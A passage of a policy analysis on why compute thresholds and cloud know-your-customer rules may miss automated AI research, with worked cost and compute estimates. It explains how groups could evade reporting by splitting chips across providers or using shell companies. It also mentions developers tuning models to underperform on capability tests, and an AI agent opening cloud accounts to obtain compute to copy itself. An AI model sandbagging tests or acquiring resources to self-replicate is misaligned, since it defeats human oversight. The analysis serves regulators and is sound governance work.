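One H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours for a training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). That would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, or $190 million at October's price of $2.74. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6.9 million hours and cost $19 million at the October price. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to finish the larger run in 90 days, and 3,200 to finish the smaller one.

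Some developers near the frontier apparently spend much less than the larger figure. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai spent about $27 million on all its final training runs over a year, and MiniMax about $32 million. At October's price, those sums would buy 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The companies may have paid less for their chips, but MiniMax would have had to pay about a sixth of that price to afford even one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Z.ai has therefore probably produced models only months behind the frontier without coming near the American thresholds, and some of them may have been below the EU's.

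### How better research erodes a fixed threshold

Legal thresholds stay fixed while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The 700-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2026 averages about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the American thresholds and close to the EU's.

Automated research could speed up these efficiency gains. If the pace doubled, each year would bring as much progress as two years do now, or about a 6.5-fold gain. After two years, the same capability would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds and would cost $4.5 million at October's price. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, so this case is realistic, at least inside one lab.

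The 700-fold figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from GPT-2-level models and may not hold at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The lowest covers only pre-training at small scale, and the same researchers found 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The highest covers all of training, including post-training.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in two years | Cost at October's price | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
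|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | $85 million | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $21 million | 2.1 years |
| 6.5-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $4.5 million | 1.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | 1 year |

Every row starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Even at the slowest rate, developers could reach it with less than half that compute in two years. Estimates of when the EU's threshold fails range from next year to the 2030s, so regulators shouldn't plan around any single figure.

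### What the count leaves out

Compute used for experiments is the largest omission from training-compute totals. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. This was a sensible way to separate research from training when people did the research, but an AI agent can run experiments, interpret them and change the training recipe without any person learning from the results.

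Under the guidelines' general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Read literally, the guidelines might therefore require a company to count compute from experiments run by AI agents but not from the same experiments run by people. The Commission probably didn't intend this. Its guidelines aren't binding, and it says the list of exclusions may change.

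Counting automated experiments wouldn't bring the twelve-person company under the American laws. Half of its $50 million goes to experiments and AI researchers, so including both would roughly double its total to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting them would matter more for a frontier lab, which spends only a small part of its research budget on final runs. But one experiment can improve several models, so a regulator would need a rule for dividing its compute among them.

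The thresholds also leave out most inference compute, although labs now use much more of it for research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The EU does count inference used to produce private training data, including samples the developer throws away. That compute doesn't count if the data is public, so a company could get under the threshold by publishing its dataset.

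A model trained with less compute can also make up for it at inference, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it makes many attempts. He finds that the EU threshold, the now-revoked American executive order that introduced a 10²⁶ threshold, and Britain's voluntary code do not account for inference.

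In both the EU and California, the compute used to train a downloaded model counts towards a modified model's total, though it probably does not count when deciding who meets California's definition of a developer.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can also keep a capable model below the thresholds. In the EU, a developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the teacher. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the student takes 5 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, the student could acquire much of the teacher's ability with a hundredth of the compute. It would then be below every threshold for systemic risk or frontier models. California's law mentions modifications to an earlier model, but a student trained from scratch isn't obviously one. New York's original clause would have covered distillation directly.

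### Why thresholds still find the leaders

These gaps mostly help followers. The leaders can use better algorithms too, and have usually done so to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of compute over a very wide range. A lab that wants the best model still has good reason to make its training run as large as it can afford.

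The first model to reach a new level of capability will therefore probably be above the thresholds. A regulator most needs to hear about a model at that point, because nobody has yet studied what models at that level can do. So Ansari treats thresholds as a useful pre-screen for models that deserve a closer look, not a complete system of regulation.

Compute thresholds can miss even frontier models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put one of the leading models of 2025 below California's threshold. Regulators would hardly have overlooked GPT-5, but that is because OpenAI is a large and closely watched company, not because of the compute used to train the model.

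How much the gaps matter depends on which danger lawmakers fear. If it is AI rapidly improving itself inside a lab with hundreds of thousands of chips, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will probably cover that lab. The threshold is less useful if the fear is that many groups will get a model able to help build a biological weapon, because it covers the first such model but misses more and more of the later ones. Lawmakers would then have only a short warning, since open models are about three months behind on average.

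### Should the threshold move?

The EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. It had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

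It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. To stay at the frontier, it has to rise with the largest training runs. If those grow four to five times a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would become roughly 2 × 10²⁷ in two years. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, so a threshold meant to keep covering that level has to fall too. At 2.5-fold a year, it would drop to 1.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 9 × 10²³ in five. A training run of that last size would cost less than $2 million at today's rental price, and a threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models.

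Both laws favour raising their compute thresholds. The California Legislature wants the yearly review of the law's definitions to keep them focused on models "at the frontier". The European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own, but that power is meant to keep it in line with the state of the art. Raising the thresholds would exempt companies whose models have fallen behind, and also more of the followers that can now build what only a frontier lab could before.

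California can't raise or lower its threshold quickly, because the yearly review can only make recommendations and any change takes a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. If efficiency improves 6.5-fold a year and the legislature takes a year to change the threshold, equally capable models will by then need less than a sixth of the compute they needed at the start.

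### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could test capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. The EU's law already defines systemic risk by comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and it uses compute only to create a presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is too weak to qualify, so the Commission can exempt some of those tens of models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

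That second power could cover a strong model made with little compute. But the Commission would have to find the model first, because its developer has no duty to report it. The Commission has also given low priority this year to the criteria for designating models, according to LexisNexis.

Open models are unusually easy to test, because a government can download the weights and doesn't need the developer's permission or an honest estimate of compute. But by then everyone else can download them too. Testing a model before release would need the developer's cooperation or a law requiring it.

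Test results can also be wrong. GLM 5.3 may have failed the speedrun because of its harness, so a regulator relying on that result might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do research. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a known test, or could tune it to do badly if they wanted to avoid regulation. It is therefore safest to use tests to add models to those that meet the compute threshold, and a poor score alone should not be enough to remove a model.

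### Regulating the company instead

Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the law should pick out companies rather than models, using a measure such as their spending on AI research and development. Such a measure would cover the experiments and inference that training compute leaves out, and nobody would have to decide which model an experiment belonged to. It would also suit duties that concern the whole company, such as security and oversight of internal use.

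California's test also applies to the company, but it measures revenue, which shows whether a company can afford to comply but gives little indication of what it is building. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the same revenue test. That change probably made the law less suited to governing automated research, because it exempts start-ups that spend heavily on compute but have no sales.

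A threshold of $100 million a year in spending on research and development compute would cover both Z.ai and MiniMax, even though neither seems to have come near 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. It would miss the twelve-person company. A $20 million threshold would cover that company in its fifth month, before its final training run began, but would also cover many businesses whose AI research has nothing to do with frontier models. Neither threshold would cover a group that spends $1 million a year.

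Spending thresholds also become less effective over time. A fixed sum buys more research as algorithms improve, and a company that replaces its engineers with an open model spends less on salaries for the same work, so automation could keep it below the threshold. It would be harder to avoid a rule that covered any company that either trained a very large model or spent heavily on AI research of any kind. Regulators would then need to know what private companies spend on computing. A start-up has little reason to publish that figure, but if it rents its chips, its cloud provider has a record of what it spends.

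## Can cloud providers and chip controls see who is doing automated research?

A start-up can keep its computing budget secret from the public, but not from the company that rents it the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make use of this by giving companies that supply computing power to very large AI projects duties similar to those of banks. Banks must identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them.

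In 2023 the projects worth watching were enormous training runs. Automated research can use as much compute without any single job looking unusual.

### A rule borrowed from banking

Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they can easily convert a customer's bill into a total number of operations. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a legal threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would check that the customer is a real company and find out who directs it and who ultimately controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

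The provider would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. The government could then order the provider to cut them off. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, which is an advantage over controls on chip sales because nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring.

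Egan and Heim expected few customers to be affected. They suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million. They thought most customers would be either far below that level or clearly above it. Orders that large usually go through a sales team anyway.

### What a provider can observe

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what providers could check without reading their customers' code. The table summarizes their findings.

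| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
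| Code, data, model settings | Normally no | No need to |

A frontier training run is fairly easy to recognise from the middle rows. In 2024, it would have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and having little contact with the internet. Software can learn to spot such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on records of AI jobs told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

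Purpose is much harder to establish. A provider can ask what a customer is doing but usually can't verify the answer. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses chip features to hide a customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machines.

### What the law requires now

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a very large model. Critics said the identity checks would harm privacy, make American providers less competitive and do little to stop hackers. The rule would not have covered American customers, so a start-up in California could have rented any number of chips without being reported.

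The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, and the proposed rule seems never to have become final. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. That suggests providers have no general duty to make such reports now.

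Export controls have moved further. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power isn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

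A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February to get a licence.

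Under BIS's formula, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many for a year would cost about $18 million at October's price, and in that time they could perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is far lower than the frontier thresholds in American state laws, and it applies regardless of how many jobs the customer runs.

This rule is probably the closest thing to KYC for compute in force in the United States, because data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But whether it applies depends only on nationality and capacity. The twelve-person company from earlier sections would rent about 2,100 H100s during its six months of research, nearly three times the threshold. Its provider's chip suppliers would need a licence if the company were headquartered in Shanghai, but the rule wouldn't apply if it were headquartered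 in San Francisco.

Enforcement may be weak too, because the Commerce Department now has to enforce a rule it may have opposed. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official whom TechSpot quotes, takes this as evidence that Commerce resisted it "to the bitter end".

Two bills would go further. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would write remote access into export-control law itself. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval before this Congress ends.

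The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted, such as location signals or on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move its chips first. Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or why.

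The EU has no close equivalent to know-your-customer rules for compute. Its AI Act places duties on companies that develop or deploy AI, and its energy rules make large data centres report figures such as power use, but not who their customers are. China has stricter identity checks and requires cloud customers to register under their real names. Neither the EU nor China appears to require cloud providers to report automated research.

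### A thousand researchers and no large job

Suppose a law requires providers to report any single training job of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposal. Two customers rent 3,200 H100s each for 90 days, each paying about $19 million.

The first customer trains one model. The job reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of the 90 days, and the provider reports it.

The second customer does automated research. Half its chips run 66 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy can serve 15 agents, the customer has about a thousand AI researchers. The other half run the experiments, with enough capacity for 187 runs of OpenRSI's optimiser task. Training the largest model in that task takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the legal trigger, so the provider has nothing to report.

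| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 3,200 H100s for 90 days | 3,200 H100s for 90 days |
| Total compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest training job | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Reported? | Yes | No |

Lowering the trigger wouldn't help much. To cover the second customer's largest job, the trigger would have to apply to training runs that cost about $8,000, which a university department can afford. The second customer could also stay under that trigger by training only the smallest model in the task, about 196,000 times.

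The second customer runs small experiments because they are a cheap way to do research, not to hide anything. The provider sees half the chips producing text and the other half running short training jobs at all hours. A software company with coding agents and a busy machine-learning team would look much the same. Heim and colleagues list experimental design as a separate kind of AI work, but they expected scale to be one of the main ways to tell the kinds apart, and scale doesn't help here.

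### Counting everything a customer uses

A rule based on total use would treat the two customers alike. Egan and Heim's original scheme was closer to this than the rule the government later proposed, because it counted all of a customer's chip-hours. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second customer would trigger the 50% warning after one quarter and reach the threshold after two. But a running total needs a time limit, because without one, a retailer that kept 760 H100s busy recommending products would also reach the threshold in a little over two years.

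Counting how many chips a customer has at once, as the new export rule does, is simpler, but the threshold is hard to set. At the end of 2025, at least five million H100-equivalents were available to everyone outside the five big labs. The last column below shows how many customers that stock could supply if each had just enough chips to reach the threshold.

| Report customers with at least | Yearly rent | Twelve-person company? | Group spending $1 million a year? | Rough maximum of customers |
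|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 H100s | $77 million | No | No | 1,600 |
| 760 H100s | $18 million | Yes, from the first day | No | 6,600 |
| 42 H100s | $1 million | Yes | Yes | 120,000 |

The world's stock may be ten million rather than five million, but big companies hold much of it, so there should be far fewer customers than the table shows. The middle row looks workable. It would cover the twelve-person company six months before its large training run, when none of the developer laws or training-compute thresholds would. The bottom row would cover many businesses and universities that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

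Even the middle row would cover drug companies, banks and film studios. Lawmakers could exempt harmless uses, but then somebody would have to check the use. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the November export rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies. A provider that can't read its customer's code may have to take the customer's word that a cluster is running such a system.

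Automatic classification wouldn't solve this either. Suppose 2,000 customers are above the threshold and 20 of them are doing automated frontier research. If software classified customers with 95% accuracy, which is generous, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 99 others, so about five out of six reports would be mistaken.

How much that matters depends on what happens after a report. The scheme would be intolerable if the customer were cut off, but a hundred unnecessary calls would be a small burden if a regulator only phoned to ask what the customer was doing. A total-use rule therefore makes most sense as a way to list the companies a regulator should know about.

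### Getting out of sight

One way for a group to avoid the list is to split its chips between providers. The twelve-person company, for example, could rent about 700 H100s from each of three. Splitting a single large training run this way slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Separate experiments don't need that constant exchange, and the AI researchers can send each other results as text. Automated research is therefore easier to split between providers than the work Egan and Heim designed their scheme for.

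Providers could compare customer lists, and cryptographic methods would let them find names in common without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, though the government has allowed them to share information about cybersecurity threats. Matching names also fails if a group rents from each provider through a different shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring American companies to disclose their owners would help, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

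An AI agent could also complicate oversight by opening cloud accounts itself. Egan and Heim raise this possibility in a footnote about a model that tries to get more compute to copy itself. Identity checks would at least require a real person or company behind every account.

A group could also rent compute abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips. If their governments agreed on common rules, those rules would cover most rented compute, but one large country that stayed out could attract anyone who disliked them.

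Hardware that users own rather than rent is a larger gap. A small group can buy the two dozen chips needed to run Kimi K3, and the biggest technology companies own hundreds of thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues want a company's internal use to be treated like a customer's. They also note that cloud companies with close ties to AI labs have a strong incentive to help those labs report falsely, so KYC for leading labs would also require outside inspection of the provider.

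Finally, a group could use chips scattered across many places. In decentralised training, each participant trains a copy of the model for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. In 2026, participants used this method to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the ordinary internet, and they could join without anyone's approval. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The same training would cost under $1 million on rented H100s.

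Decentralised training therefore can't yet replace a frontier data centre. Distributing the work would matter more if the participants were running experiments, since experiments require little data to pass between machines.

### Checking how people use the model

Regulators could instead watch how people use AI models. Whether this is possible depends on how a group runs its AI researchers. If it rents bare chips and loads Kimi K3 itself, the provider can't normally see what it asks the model to do. If it pays a hosting company to run the model, its requests pass through the host's systems, so in principle the host could notice a customer using a thousand agents to design optimisers.

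Ansari examines 20 ways to govern AI at the point of use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, though that count considers only whether the technology exists. He finds none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Controls on a host's platform can at least survive fine-tuning, unlike safeguards built into the model.

Identity checks are harder here than for large clusters. Ansari contrasts a few customers who commit to long training jobs with a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Reading those requests would also invade privacy much more than counting chip-hours.

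A clumsy US attempt to restrict access to AI models in June 2026 showed how little even a leading lab may know about its users. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers.

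Anthropic could at least do that, because it controlled the only copies. But many companies can host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one host's questions can use the same model elsewhere. Monitoring would work only if nearly all hosts took part, and a group with its own chips could still avoid it.

### Should the check move into the chip?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governance should apply to computation wherever it happens. A chip could keep a secure record of what it ran and sign it with a built-in key so an inspector could tell the record was genuine. This is called attestation. The paper discusses logging training runs this way and limiting how much compute a chip provides for work without such a record. Unlike KYC, this could cover chips that companies own and chips in other countries.

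Attestation could also ease the conflict with privacy. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might prove one fact about a job, such as how much compute it took or which safety test it passed, without revealing anything else. Such methods hadn't been fully tested in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges other obstacles, including the chips already in service, the difficulty of running the system at scale and the threat to civil liberties.

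Chip controls could also miss automated research. The second customer's chips would log thousands of small, unremarkable jobs, which a limit on large unrecorded jobs would never affect. To catch this work, the chips would have to add up an owner's use across all its hardware. That would enforce the total-use rule better, but it would leave the same uncertainty about what the computing was for.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects compute-based controls to remain important for large frontier models but to miss many other dangerous ones. Kembery says these controls depend on three conditions: few companies can afford frontier models, compute gives advance warning of what a model can do, and large data centres are hard to hide. Small, hidden and open models weaken all three, as do decentralised training and ways to improve an existing model that need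 little compute. Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier AI finds better algorithms that reduce the compute everyone else needs to build something dangerous.

Events since 2024 support part of this. Open models have come close to the frontier, and a group can post-train one on a dangerous task for less than the price of a car. Providers are unlikely to notice a job that small. But the best open models still need a rack of expensive chips, and testing ideas at scale takes thousands of chips. The slipstream effect also depends on someone at the frontier finding better algorithms first, and that work is still concentrated in very large data centres.

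Kembery's warning therefore applies more to misuse than to frontier research. Khawam also thinks export controls can still reduce the risk after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one chokepoint, though smugglers evade the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up.

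The same paper warns that restrictions can push people towards providers that nobody monitors, and suggests pairing monitored cloud services with subsidised access. Criminals would still go elsewhere, but the twelve-person company isn't run by criminals and would probably answer a few questions in return for cheaper chips. KYC can reach honest companies like this one, which matters because an honest company that moves too fast with automated research may be as dangerous as one with bad intentions.

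A harder objection is that reporting rules could hurt competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also build AI models or invest in the labs that do, so a rule that made start-ups explain their research plans to these companies would give valuable information to rivals. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the provider report only the customer's identity and chip-hours, while the customer explains its purpose directly to the regulator. They would also have to limit the paperwork, because compliance can be expensive and fixed costs fall hardest on small cloud companies. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.
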